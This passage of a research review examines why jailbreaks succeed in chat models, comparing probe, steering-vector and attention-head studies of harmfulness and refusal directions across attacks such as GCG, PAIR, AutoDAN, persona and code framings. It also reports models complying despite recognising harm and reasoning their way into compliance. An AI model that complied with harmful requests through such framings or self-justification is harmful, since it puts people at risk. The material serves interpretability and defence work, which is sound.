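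Subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak also stopped other types. Ball and colleagues took 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted a vector at every token while the model ran. Average success fell from 100% to under 5% in all four models. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests produced jailbreaks far more often than adding random vectors did. They conclude that different types of jailbreak may exploit a common mechanism.

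In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested five models on 300 harmful requests, each in its plain form and under 35 attack methods, for a total of 10,800 attempts per model. An automatic judge labelled each attempt a success or a failure. The researchers then trained probes to predict this label from the activation at the final prompt token, averaged over all layers and taken before the model had written anything.

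Kirch and colleagues compared linear probes with two kinds of nonlinear probe, a small neural network (MLP) and a small transformer. Nonlinear probes can separate activations with curved boundaries as well as flat ones. The researchers first tested the probes on new jailbreak attempts that used methods from the training data. Then, for each of the ten most successful methods, they trained the probes without that method and tested them on it. The table gives the accuracies of the linear and MLP probes, with averages for the unseen methods.

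| Model | Linear, familiar | MLP, familiar | Linear, unseen | MLP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 75% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 86% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 81% | 64% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 87% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 81% | 41% | 51% |

The nonlinear probes had no real advantage over the linear ones on familiar jailbreak methods, and both often did worse than random guessing on unseen methods. The exception was Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

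Success rates varied between methods, from near zero to over 90% in Ministral, so a probe could have reached its high accuracy on familiar methods partly by recognising which method had produced the prompt. That shortcut would fail on a new method. Differences in success rate could also distort the scores on unseen methods, because the probes trained on equal numbers of successes and failures. But Kirch, Field and Casper balanced the test sets in an earlier version of the study, which covered only Gemma 7B. Average accuracy on unseen methods was still only 64% for linear probes and 59% for MLPs.

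Ball and Kirch asked different questions, which partly reconciles their results. Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks with plain requests, while Kirch and colleagues mostly compared jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that didn't. If every attack, successful or not, moves a prompt away from the harmful region, the movement will appear in Ball's vectors but will not help Kirch's probes predict success. In the Llama models, Lin and colleagues' failed prompts did move away from the harmful region.

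This comparison contradicts the claim that a single movement explains all jailbreaks. A shared component probably exists, since the vectors transfer so well between attack types, but what decides whether a given attempt succeeds seems to vary with the attack and the model. Kirch and colleagues allow that a universal feature might exist that their probes could not find, so their result is evidence only against a simple common feature.

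### How much of this is cause?

In the earlier version of their study, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) had only correlational evidence that jailbreaks work by lowering perceived harmfulness. The 2026 version adds an intervention. If $v$ is a jailbreak vector and $h$ the harmfulness direction, the residual vector is what remains of $v$ once its component along $h$ has gone:

$$r = v - \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h$$

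For example, if $h$ = (1, 0) and $v$ = (−3, 4), the jailbreak lowers the harm reading by 3 and moves the activation by 4 in another direction. Subtracting $v$ from the jailbreak's activation reverses both changes. Subtracting the residual, (0, 4), reverses only the second and leaves the harm reading low. If lost harmfulness explains the jailbreak, subtracting the residual should be much worse at restoring refusal than subtracting $v$.

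In most models, removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors made them much less effective at stopping jailbreaks. In Vicuna 13B, 2% of the jailbreaks still worked after the researchers subtracted the full vectors, compared with 48% for the residual vectors, which lacked that direction, and 66% for random ones. Removing the direction therefore eliminated about 70% of the vectors' advantage over random ones. The loss was about half in Qwen 1.5 14B but only 3% in MPT 7B, where the residual vectors worked almost as well as the originals. Ball and colleagues conclude that harmfulness suppression is a central mechanism in almost all the models but not the only one. They also note that a single direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm, so the residual vectors may still contain some of it.

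This is the best causal evidence for the drift account, but it is weaker than it looks. Subtracting a jailbreak vector that points away from harm amounts to adding one that points toward it, and adding Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction makes models refuse even harmless questions. An edit that can make a model refuse a harmless question will also tend to make it refuse a jailbreak, whatever made the jailbreak work.

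Lin and colleagues tested causation differently, by adding movement along the acceptance direction to the search objective of automatic attacks. One attack then succeeded more often in most models, but another showed no consistent gain. Some prompts changed so much that the model answered a different question. The search also altered the prompts' wording along with the activations, so the movement may not have caused the gains.

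Kirch and colleagues changed the models' activations without changing the wording of the prompts. For a linear probe, they added or subtracted the probe's weight vector. For a nonlinear (MLP) probe, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction moved towards jailbreak success or failure. They tested these edits on 100 plain harmful requests and kept only settings that barely affected general knowledge scores. Averaged over the five models, compliance was 21% without any edit. Edits towards success raised it to 41% with the MLP probe and 28% with the linear probe, while edits towards failure lowered it to 5% with the MLP probe and 15% with the linear probe.

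The MLP's larger effect is weak evidence for Kirch and colleagues' claim that the features behind jailbreaks are nonlinear. When they used probes from a single middle layer, the linear edits were stronger in both directions, raising compliance to 33% against 22% for the MLP and lowering it to 13% against 16%, although the checks on the model's general ability were looser. The probes pick out features that influence compliance, but the tests used plain requests, so they do not establish that actual jailbreaks work by changing those features.

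The correlation between drift and jailbreak success is reasonably well supported. Successful jailbreaks usually have a lower harm reading than the plain request, though the size of the drop predicts success poorly, and in Vicuna 7B the reading can rise instead. There is evidence from several models that drift causes jailbreaks to succeed, but almost none from MPT 7B. Ball's and Kirch's interventions acted on every token, including those of the answer, so they could have restored refusal directly without correcting how the model represented the request. A stricter test would raise the harm reading only at the end of the request, and only to the level of the plain request. If the model then refused, there would be much stronger evidence that the lower reading had caused the jailbreak to succeed.

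## How does the reading of harm change from layer to layer?

The two studies that disagreed about Vicuna 7B measured jailbreaks at different layers. Probing every layer shows more than either measurement, because a model that never represents a prompt as harmful can look the same at layer 10 as one that does so at layer 20.

### Why early layers reveal little about harm

At the bottom of the network, a token's vector encodes little more than which token it is. In the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?", the word "kill" looks violent by itself. Attention can combine it with "process" only at "process" and later tokens, and the model may need several layers to represent what the two words mean together. The template tokens start with even less information about the request, because they are the same in every prompt.

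*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* cites older probing research on the order in which a language model usually processes text. Early layers encode word identity, punctuation and word forms, middle layers encode the meaning of the sentence, and late layers encode its purpose in context. Harmful intent depends on purpose and context, so it should become readable in the late layers.

Probe accuracy fits this order. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a linear probe at each layer on 3,600 prompts from a safety benchmark with added attacks. Accuracy on 400 other prompts ranged from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. Shallow layers have barely combined the words, so even 76% is high and suggests that vocabulary and style separate many of the prompts. A moderately accurate early probe is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

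### Attacks that read as safe at first

The broadest layer-by-layer study of jailbreaks appeared in 2024 as *JailbreakLens* and was revised in 2026 as *JailbreakScope*. In the revised version, He, Wang and colleagues tested five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They kept only jailbreaks that produced a concrete, usable answer to the harmful request. An automatic judge selected candidates, and the researchers then checked them by hand.

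Linear, clustering-based and PCA-based probes were trained at each layer on the last token of matched harmful and safe prompts based on AdvBench. In Llama 2 7B, all three approached 99% accuracy on unseen prompts from about layer 10.

Most jailbreaks read as safe in roughly the first ten layers. Over the last ten, some came to read as harmful, while others still read as safe at the end of the network.

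He and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce this difference. They scored each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, by how strongly its output favours a refusal word over an affirmative one:

$$\text{refusal score} = F(x)\cdot u_{\text{Sorry}} - F(x)\cdot u_{\text{Sure}}$$

Here $F(x)$ is what the head adds to the residual stream on prompt $x$, and $u$ is the vector the model uses to compute a word's score as the next token. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 most to affirmation. The table gives their activity under each attack. On this scale, the refusal head averages 1 on plain harmful requests and −0.08 on safe ones, while the affirmation head averages −0.02 on plain harmful requests and 1 on safe ones.

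| Attack | Type | Probe in the last layers | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Nested fiction | Safe | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting within a task | Safe | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon | Code completion | Safe | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | Evolved templates | Near the boundary | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN | Evolved prompts | Harmful | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a second model | Harmful | 1.00 | 0.98 |
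| GCG | Optimised suffix | Moves towards harmful | 1.00 | 0.98 |

He et al. conclude that every attack suppresses refusal components and strengthens affirmative ones, but their measurements vary by attack and model. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength in Llama 2 7B, and AutoDAN barely activated the affirmation head. ReNeLLM cut the refusal head's activity to 0.38 in Llama 2 7B but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B.

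The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer, to see what words that activation would lead the model to write. In Llama 2 7B, safe prompts produced words like "Sure" from about layer 18 and harmful ones produced refusals. DeepInception and ReNeLLM prompts produced task words and affirmations, with no refusals at any of the layers shown. One GCG example had both "Sure" and "Sorry" among its top five words at the same time, and "Sure" ranked higher in the last few layers. One PAIR example produced refusal words through the final layer.

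A successful jailbreak can produce refusal words in the final layer because, in some cases, the model began to refuse and then supplied the harmful content anyway. In these cases, the activations at the end of the prompt correctly predicted the opening words but not the whole answer.

### What the probes were reading

The safe readings in early layers are doubtful evidence for He and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks share a core mechanism, deceiving the model about harm. The probes were less accurate in those layers even on the plain prompts they were trained to classify, so the model may not yet have computed whether a prompt is harmful. A safe reading in late layers is more informative, but probes trained on plain prompts may transfer poorly to jailbreaks, as Wang and colleagues' probes did to unfamiliar data.

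The probes may also have measured the model's upcoming refusal instead of harm, since the model refused one set of training prompts and answered the other. When He and colleagues decoded the clustering and PCA probes' directions into words, the safe end gave "Sure" and "certain" and the harmful end gave "cannot" and "Sorry". They see this as confirmation that the directions represent safety, but one would equally expect these words from a refusal direction.

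Two findings about PAIR appear to conflict. He and colleagues' probes classified PAIR prompts as harmful in late layers, but Chua and colleagues, who measured harm and refusal separately, found that PAIR lowered the harm signal while activating refusal. Both findings could hold if He and colleagues' probes mostly detect refusal. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two studies used different Llama models.

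The same doubt applies to the link between the probes and the attention heads. The correlation between a "safe" reading and the shift in the two heads' activity ranged from 0.64 in Vicuna 7B to 0.79 in Llama 2 7B. But some correlation was almost guaranteed, because the researchers used the probe's own direction to choose the words that define the refusal score, and because later probes read a residual stream that already includes the heads' output. A stronger test would be to edit the heads' output during a jailbreak and check whether the harm reading changes.

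### A harm reading that rises with depth

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, by Mohammad and Bayazıt, seems to point the other way. They found that the harm reading climbs through the network for harmful prompts, and most steadily for jailbreaks. They computed a separate harm direction $v_l$ at each layer $l$, then took the cosine similarity between it and the activation $h_l$ at the last token:

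$$v_l \propto S_l^{-1}\left(\mu_l^{\text{harm}}-\mu_l^{\text{safe}}\right), \qquad p_l = \frac{h_l\cdot v_l}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert v_l\rVert}$$

The term in brackets is the difference of means. The matrix $S_l$ measures how much prompts with the same label vary, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions where they vary a lot, such as those for length or style. The sequence $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ is the prompt's harm trajectory.

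In Llama 3.1 8B, trajectories for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose to at least about 0.4 by the last layer. The 500 prompts tested came from the same collection used to compute the directions, so the average rise is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request. The directions were stable, with a similarity above 0.97 when the researchers recomputed them on different portions of the data.

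None of this contradicts the drift account, because a prompt is labelled harmful whether or not the jailbreak succeeds. The drift account predicts a lower reading for jailbreaks that succeed, and the average over successful and failed jailbreaks could rise even if the reading stayed flat for every successful one.

Mohammad and Bayazıt tested 200 jailbreaks that the model normally refused. They removed the harm direction at the single layer where the trajectory rose fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18. Refusals in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94.5% to 61.0%, compared with 89.0% when they removed the direction at layer 4 and 88.0% at layer 30. OLMo 2 7B showed the same pattern. This suggests that the harm reading in the middle layers helps cause refusal in these two models, and that it is strong enough to do so for many jailbreaks.

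The timing of the rise is harder to interpret. Mohammad and Bayazıt defined a prompt's onset as the first layer where its reading passed a high threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average onset was layer 7.4 for jailbreaks, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. They say the reading rises steadily for jailbreaks because these prompts conceal their intent and reveal it gradually. If so, jailbreaks should have a later onset than direct requests, but their onset was earlier.

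A simpler explanation is that the early layers respond to the form of a jailbreak, such as its length or a roleplay frame, and that the harm direction also reflects this form because such prompts were often labelled harmful. One of Mohammad and Bayazıt's control experiments supports this. They used the trajectories to classify prompts and scored the results with F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect classifier. In Llama 3.1 8B, the learned directions scored 86.3, but random directions scored 77.2. Much of the difference between the two groups of prompts must therefore be detectable without a direction specific to harm.

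Chua and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each type of attack on Llama 3.1 8B, which is more useful than an average. The persona attack activated the harm direction from layer 12 to layer 28, just as plain harmful requests did. The reading for the code attack stayed near zero at every layer. The reading for PAIR was negative at nearly every layer, most strongly in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32.

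Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded questions, so the model represents them as the opposite of harmful. This could explain the readings in the late layers, but it is unlikely to explain those in layers 0 to 4, where the model has had little chance to interpret the request. The prompt's ending is a more likely cause in those early layers, since harm readings taken at the end of a request can depend mostly on which token comes last.

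A signal of intent that rises through the layers can also fall before the output. Hoffend (2025), a student researcher writing on LessWrong, tracked 300 sets of prompts through the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. For each set, Hoffend took the distance between two prompts with different intent and subtracted the distance between two paraphrases. For ordinary harmful requests, this signal peaked at layers 75 to 77 and then fell by only 6% to 13% before the output. For 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

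One reading is that the model detects the harm and late layers override it. Hoffend offers this as a hypothesis and warns that unusual formatting could produce the same curve, since the experiment had no harmless prompts in jailbreak form. Hoffend's example jailbreak also raises a problem for this reading, because it is compared with a plain version of the same harmful request, about breaking into a car. If the distance between the two prompts shrinks in late layers, they are becoming more alike, which is closer to recovering the harmful intent than to losing it.

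### Do recognition and refusal separate in later layers?

A harm reading can only prevent a jailbreak if it leads to refusal, so several researchers have also compared the harm and refusal directions at each depth. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, calling the two directions the recognition axis and the execution axis. In early layers the directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In deep layers the similarity approached the near-zero level expected of random vectors. Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that recognizing harm is automatically tied to refusal in early layers, but that the two separate in deeper layers and jailbreaks exploit the separation.

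Their method compares a normal run of the model with one in which they disable the attention heads most responsible for refusal. Let $n$ be the average difference between harmful and benign activations in the normal run, and $m$ the same difference with the heads disabled. The two axes are then approximately:

$$v_{\text{recognition}} \propto m, \qquad v_{\text{execution}} \propto n - m$$

$m$ is meant to contain harm without refusal, so subtracting it from $n$ should leave refusal without harm. But $m$ then appears in both axes with opposite signs, and this alone can make their similarity negative. For example, if $m$ = (2, 0) and $n$ = (1, 0.5), the two differences have a similarity of 0.89, but the execution axis points along $n - m$ = (−1, 0.5), which has a similarity of −0.89 to $m$.

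This happens whenever disabling the heads makes the harmful and benign activations differ more along $m$. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers instead of taking plain averages, so the formula is only approximate, and the example doesn't prove that their early result is an artefact. But the example does show that −0.9 is poor evidence of a reflex.

The result in deep layers has a different weakness. Wu and colleagues trained each classifier on only 40 samples, and random errors in the estimated directions tend to pull their similarity towards zero. Other methods give different curves:

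| Study and model | Harm direction | Refusal direction | Similarity by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, three models | Harmful minus benign, refusal heads disabled | Change caused by those heads, harmful minus benign | About −0.9 early, near chance in deep layers |
| Chua and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful minus harmless at the request end | Harmful minus harmless at the answer start | Highest near layer 12, low from 20 to 28 |
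| Chua and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | As above | As above | 0.05 to 0.17 in most layers, with a rise at layer 28 |

In Llama, Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions are most similar in the middle layers, whereas Wu and colleagues describe the two axes as moving from opposition to independence. Token positions may explain the peak. In early layers, the template tokens have received little information about the request, so a refusal direction measured there contains little that could align with the harm direction. By the middle layers, attention has copied information about harm from the request to the template, and the two directions become similar. Later layers can then turn this information into a decision about the answer, and the directions diverge. Since both directions are computed from the same harmful and harmless prompts, the peak may show only that information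 about harm is present at both positions.

A third method avoids some of this overlap. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) replaces the usual refusal direction with one that separates successful attacks from failed ones, measured after the instruction. This direction was relatively weakly similar to the harmfulness direction across layers. Two quite different methods thus support the late separation in Llama, but neither the early opposition nor the middle peak seems to be a general property of chat models. Qwen, which both Wu and Chua tested, lacked the middle peak.

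### Telling loss from late recovery

A jailbreak's harm readings mean little unless they are compared with those of the plain request at the same layers. In the following invented example, harm in the plain request becomes readable in the middle layers of a 32-layer model, and three jailbreaks differ from that pattern in different ways.

| Prompt | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
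| Plain request | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jailbreak with lost harm | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak with late recovery | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Jailbreak with fading harm | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The reading at layer 5 does not distinguish loss, late recovery and fading. Loss requires a low reading at every layer where the plain request has a high one, but even then the model could represent the harm along another direction. In late recovery, the reading is low in the middle layers but catches up with that of the plain request by the end, a pattern some researchers also report for disguised words. In fading, the reading starts high and then drops. This is not loss in the same sense, because the model did represent the harm, though later layers may no longer be able to use it.

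A model can still fail to refuse if its harm signal recovers only in late layers. At the start of the answer, attention in layer 15 can draw only on what earlier tokens hold at that same depth, so a harm signal that first appears in the request at layer 30 cannot affect it. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's experiment, removing the harm direction weakened refusal most in the middle layers.

Of the attacks measured so far, code attacks come closest to the pattern for loss. Their readings stayed safe or near zero throughout in the studies by He and colleagues and by Chua and colleagues. AutoDAN and PAIR look like late recovery in He and colleagues' data, but the late signal may be refusal rather than harm. The persona attack in Chua and colleagues' study fits none of the three patterns. Its harm reading rose along with the plain request's and stayed high through layer 28, but the model still complied.

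## Can a model register a request as harmful and still comply?

The persona attack suggests that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. The same mismatch occurs without a jailbreak, since chat models sometimes comply with plainly worded harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Researchers can use these mistakes to separate the harm in a request from the model's decision to refuse, which normally go together.

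### What a model's mistakes reveal

Zhao and colleagues sorted plain instructions into four kinds: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmful ones that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the request end and at the last template token, and formed two clusters from the cases the model had handled correctly. They then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to. One of their measures is a difference of cosine similarities:

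$$s(h)=\cos(h,\,C_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\,C_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the activation $h$ is closer to the refused harmful cluster. If a position encodes harm, a harmful instruction that the model accepted should score above zero there. If the position encodes the decision, the same instruction should score below zero. The results differed by position:

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the request end | Closer cluster at the last template token |
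|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the last few tokens before the template. The last request token was the only position where both kinds of mistake, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, grouped by harmfulness in every model. A probe placed a token or two away could therefore miss the pattern.

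Clustering alone doesn't prove that the two positions encode different things. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the last template token might also encode the model's judgment of harm, and the model might accept a harmful instruction because that judgment is wrong. Harmful instructions may also cluster at the end of the request only because their wording or final tokens are similar.

The researchers therefore turned to interventions. They defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request, and compared it with the refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only around 0.1, but Wollschläger and colleagues showed that even two directions at right angles can affect each other when researchers edit a model's activations. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless instructions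 made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them, so the researchers could not tell from refusal rates whether the directions did different things.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which judging a request harmful and producing refusal words would lead to opposite answers. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the instruction and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmful request is therefore an affirmative word, while a word associated with refusal is correct for a harmless one.

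Zhao and colleagues illustrate the test with a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb:

| Request | Answer without an edit | After editing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction made the model refuse ordinary harmless instructions, but here it made the model answer "Certainly". A direction that promoted only refusal words or only agreement could not have both effects. Both results make sense if the edit leads the model to treat the cake request as harmful.

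The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer would also have stayed "No" if the edit had done nothing. The bomb example is more informative. If adding the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly", but it changed to "No".

Taken literally, though, that "No" means that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. The bomb example fits that conclusion only if we read the "No" as a refusal, not as an answer to the question.

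jamies, a commenter on LessWrong, objected to treating it this way. A true refusal would mean declining to answer, whereas "No" is an answer. If the refusal direction mostly produced "No" here, it had failed to produce an actual refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

Zhao, the lead author, replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, meaning that the direction makes the model produce words that express refusal in the given context. Zhao accepted that this may be shallower than the "true refusal" jamies had in mind, and left open whether models represent at all the idea of declining to answer. Zhao added that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", steering could make the model decline in some cases and still answer along the lines of "No" in others.

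The objection limits what the refusal direction can mean, but it does not weaken the evidence about the harmfulness direction. It also matters less for jailbreaks than it may seem, because suppressing words like "I'm sorry" may be enough to get an answer.

### How jailbreak prompts score

Zhao and colleagues next placed jailbreak prompts on both scales. They call the scores "beliefs", but each score only measures which cluster an activation is closer to. The refusal score was negative overall, while the harmfulness score remained large for some jailbreaks. They therefore limit the conclusion in their abstract to "certain jailbreak methods".

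Latent Guard, a classifier based on the harmfulness clusters, correctly identified 75% of persuasion prompts as harmful in Qwen2. The model therefore still represented most of these jailbreaks as recognisably harmful, but not the remaining quarter.

A jailbreak can also lower a request's harm score and still leave it high. For example, if harmless requests average 0, plain harmful requests average 0.8, and the boundary between them is 0.4, a jailbreak that scores 0.5 has moved most of the way to the boundary but is still on the harmful side. Zhao's results can therefore be consistent with those of Ball and colleagues, who found lower harm scores for every type of successful jailbreak they examined in Vicuna 13B.

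Zhao and colleagues found this separation between recognition and behaviour outside jailbreaks too. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions changed what the models did but had minimal impact on the harmfulness readings. They also found that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A harmfulness direction averaged over many categories could therefore give a low reading for a jailbreak about fraud, for example, because it fits that category poorly.

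### Harm and compliance at the same time

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) propose in *JBShield* that a model can recognise a jailbroken request as harmful and still comply, because the jailbreak adds a second concept that favours compliance and overrides the concept of harm. They tested five models from the Mistral, Vicuna and Llama families with nine kinds of attack.

To extract a harm concept, they paired harmful prompts with benign ones at random and subtracted the activations at the last token. With $d_i$ as the difference for pair $i$, the concept is the unit vector $v$ that captures as much of these differences as possible:

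$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\sum_i (d_i\cdot v)^2$$

They repeated this with jailbreak prompts in place of the plain harmful ones, which gave a harm concept for each attack. They then subtracted plain harmful prompts from jailbreaks to get what they call the jailbreak concept, which this report calls the compliance concept. Finally, they multiplied each vector by the model's output matrix to find the words it makes more likely. The table shows some of the results for layer 24 of Mistral 7B.

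| Prompts | Words for the harm concept | Words for the compliance concept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | caution, warning | Not applicable |
| GCG, an optimised suffix | caution, warning | CHANT, Subject |
| PAIR, rewriting | caution, warning | yes, sure |
| AutoDAN, evolved prompts | character, persona, caution | character, persona |
| Base64, an encoding | decode, unfortunately | decode, interpretation |
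| Puzzler, indirect clues | bekan, implement | bekan, occas |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models recognise harm in jailbreak prompts much as they do in plain ones. The words associated with the harm concept support this for GCG and PAIR, but hardly for Puzzler. The words for the compliance concept are also uneven, since "yes" and "sure" suggest agreement while "decode" only describes the task. Subtracting benign prompts from jailbreaks captures every difference between them, which is probably why AutoDAN's persona appears under both concepts.

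A control experiment in *JBShield* is more informative than the words in the table. It replaced the harmful content in 850 AutoDAN prompts with benign content and left the rest of the jailbreak in place. If the harm concept responds to content, it should disappear from these prompts. It appeared in only 3% of them in Llama 2 7B, 7% in Llama 3 8B and 9% in Vicuna 7B, but in 81% in both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. In those last two models, one of which is the source of the words in the table, the supposed harm concept responds largely to the form of the jailbreak.

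The Llama results are much stronger evidence of recognition. The *JBShield* detector flags a prompt only if it activates both concepts. In the two Llama models, the detector was 97% to 98% accurate on an equal mix of AutoDAN jailbreaks and benign prompts, so more than 90% of the jailbreaks must have activated the harm concept. AutoDAN succeeded about 60% of the time against these models in a separate test, so most of the successful prompts probably activated it as well.

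It is less certain whether this concept represents harm or refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured it at the last token, where Zhao's clusters followed the model's behaviour, and for several attacks the words associated with it include "sorry". Their interventions raise the same doubt. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 61% of the time on average. Strengthening only the harm concept reduced this to 13%, and weakening only the compliance concept reduced it to 12%. If jailbreaks left recognition of harm intact and blocked only its effect on refusal, strengthening that recognition should have achieved little. Either the attacks had already weakened the harm concept, or strengthening it also raised the refusal signal directly.

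### A gap between recognition and enforcement

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security, 2026), Liu, He and colleagues investigated whether jailbreaks succeed because models fail to encode harm or because they encode it without acting on it. They studied seven Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers trained a small neural network at each layer to classify text as harmful or benign from the activation at the last token. The harmful examples were 1,000 sexually explicit image captions, and the benign ones were 1,000 AI-written descriptions of home life. The researchers then modified harmful prompts in 16 ways, such as putting a fictional or artistic framing before or after the prompt, introducing a role, or adding an irrelevant pleasant sentence.

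Changing a prompt's meaning or framing reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes flagged 91.1% of prompts from a public jailbreak benchmark as unsafe. Liu and colleagues call this a recognition–enforcement gap, and suggest that later layers override the safety signal because training has strongly reinforced following instructions and completing tasks.

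The paper acknowledges that the probes do not show that a model understands malicious intent or uses the features they detect. The probes' training data are a reason for even more caution, because a probe could separate explicit captions from cosy domestic scenes by vocabulary alone. In Qwen 3 4B, separation was already strong at the first layer, before the model had combined much of the text.

Their combined detector, which draws on several layers, appears to flag nearly all harmless prompts as harmful. On a mixed dataset of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, the Llama 3.1 8B version caught 99.1% of the harmful prompts, but only 84.9% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Together with its overall accuracy of 84.3%, these figures imply that about 844 in every 1,000 prompts were harmful and that the detector flagged about 149 of the other 156, or roughly 95%. The figures for five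 other models imply false-alarm rates of about 90% or more.

On three other datasets, the detector raised no false alarms. The false alarm rate evidently depends on the kind of harmless text, so the 91.1% figure means little without a matching figure for harmless prompts in jailbreak form. The small 6% drop is ambiguous for the same reason, since a probe that classifies anything unlike a domestic scene as harmful would also usually flag harmful requests framed as fiction.

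Even by these probes' measure, recognition varied by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes detected prompts with an added opening well in early layers but much less well in deeper ones. Added endings mainly disrupted detection in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues found no type of change to a prompt that the probes detected consistently at every layer, so whether recognition appears to survive depends partly on which layer they chose.

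### Which attacks leave the harm reading intact?

Across these studies, some attacks preserve the harm reading much better than others:

| Attack | Harm reading | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Intact at the request end (Chua and colleagues) | Fairly strong, because harm and refusal have separate directions |
| Persuasion | Recognisable in 75% of prompts in Qwen2 (Zhao and colleagues) | Moderate, and the rate may differ in other models |
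| AutoDAN | Present in two Llama models (Zhang and colleagues) | Moderate, because the signal may partly be refusal |
| PAIR | Below zero (Chua and colleagues), but a harm concept is present in Mistral (Zhang and colleagues) | Conflicting |
| Code | Near zero (Chua and colleagues) | Fairly strong for the usual direction, but harm could lie along another |
| Fictional opening | High in early layers, mostly missed in the last ones in Qwen 3 4B (Liu and colleagues) | Weak, because of the probes' training data |

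The disagreement about PAIR probably arises because what Zhang and colleagues labelled harm is the refusal signal that Chua and colleagues found. This is particularly likely in Mistral, where the harm concept also responded to harmless prompts.

A harm reading can also start high and then fall without any attack. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports this in s1.1 7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. When the researchers derived the harmfulness direction from prompt tokens, harmful requests scored as highly harmful before the reasoning began. The reading then dropped at sentences in which the model justified complying, whichever tokens the researchers had used to derive the direction. The model's recognition of harm had weakened at those sentences, so it was no longer simply failing to act on what it had recognised.

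Personas remain the clearest case of a model registering harm at the end of the request and still complying. Chowdhury and colleagues found the same pattern in roleplay.

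## Where does the refusal signal weaken between the request and the answer?

In a successful roleplay jailbreak, the model's recognition of harm stops producing a refusal somewhere between the request and the first word of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for that point by following the difference between harmful and benign requests through four models. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) searched for the fewest edits that restore the refusal in individual jailbreaks.

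### One contrast measured at two positions

Chowdhury and colleagues started from 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 400 in HarmBench, both safety benchmarks. For each, they wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both versions into four roleplays, such as a military briefing and a historical case study. Models refused 41% to 99% of the harmful requests without a roleplay, depending on the model and benchmark, but only 0% to 10% with one, averaged over the four roleplays.

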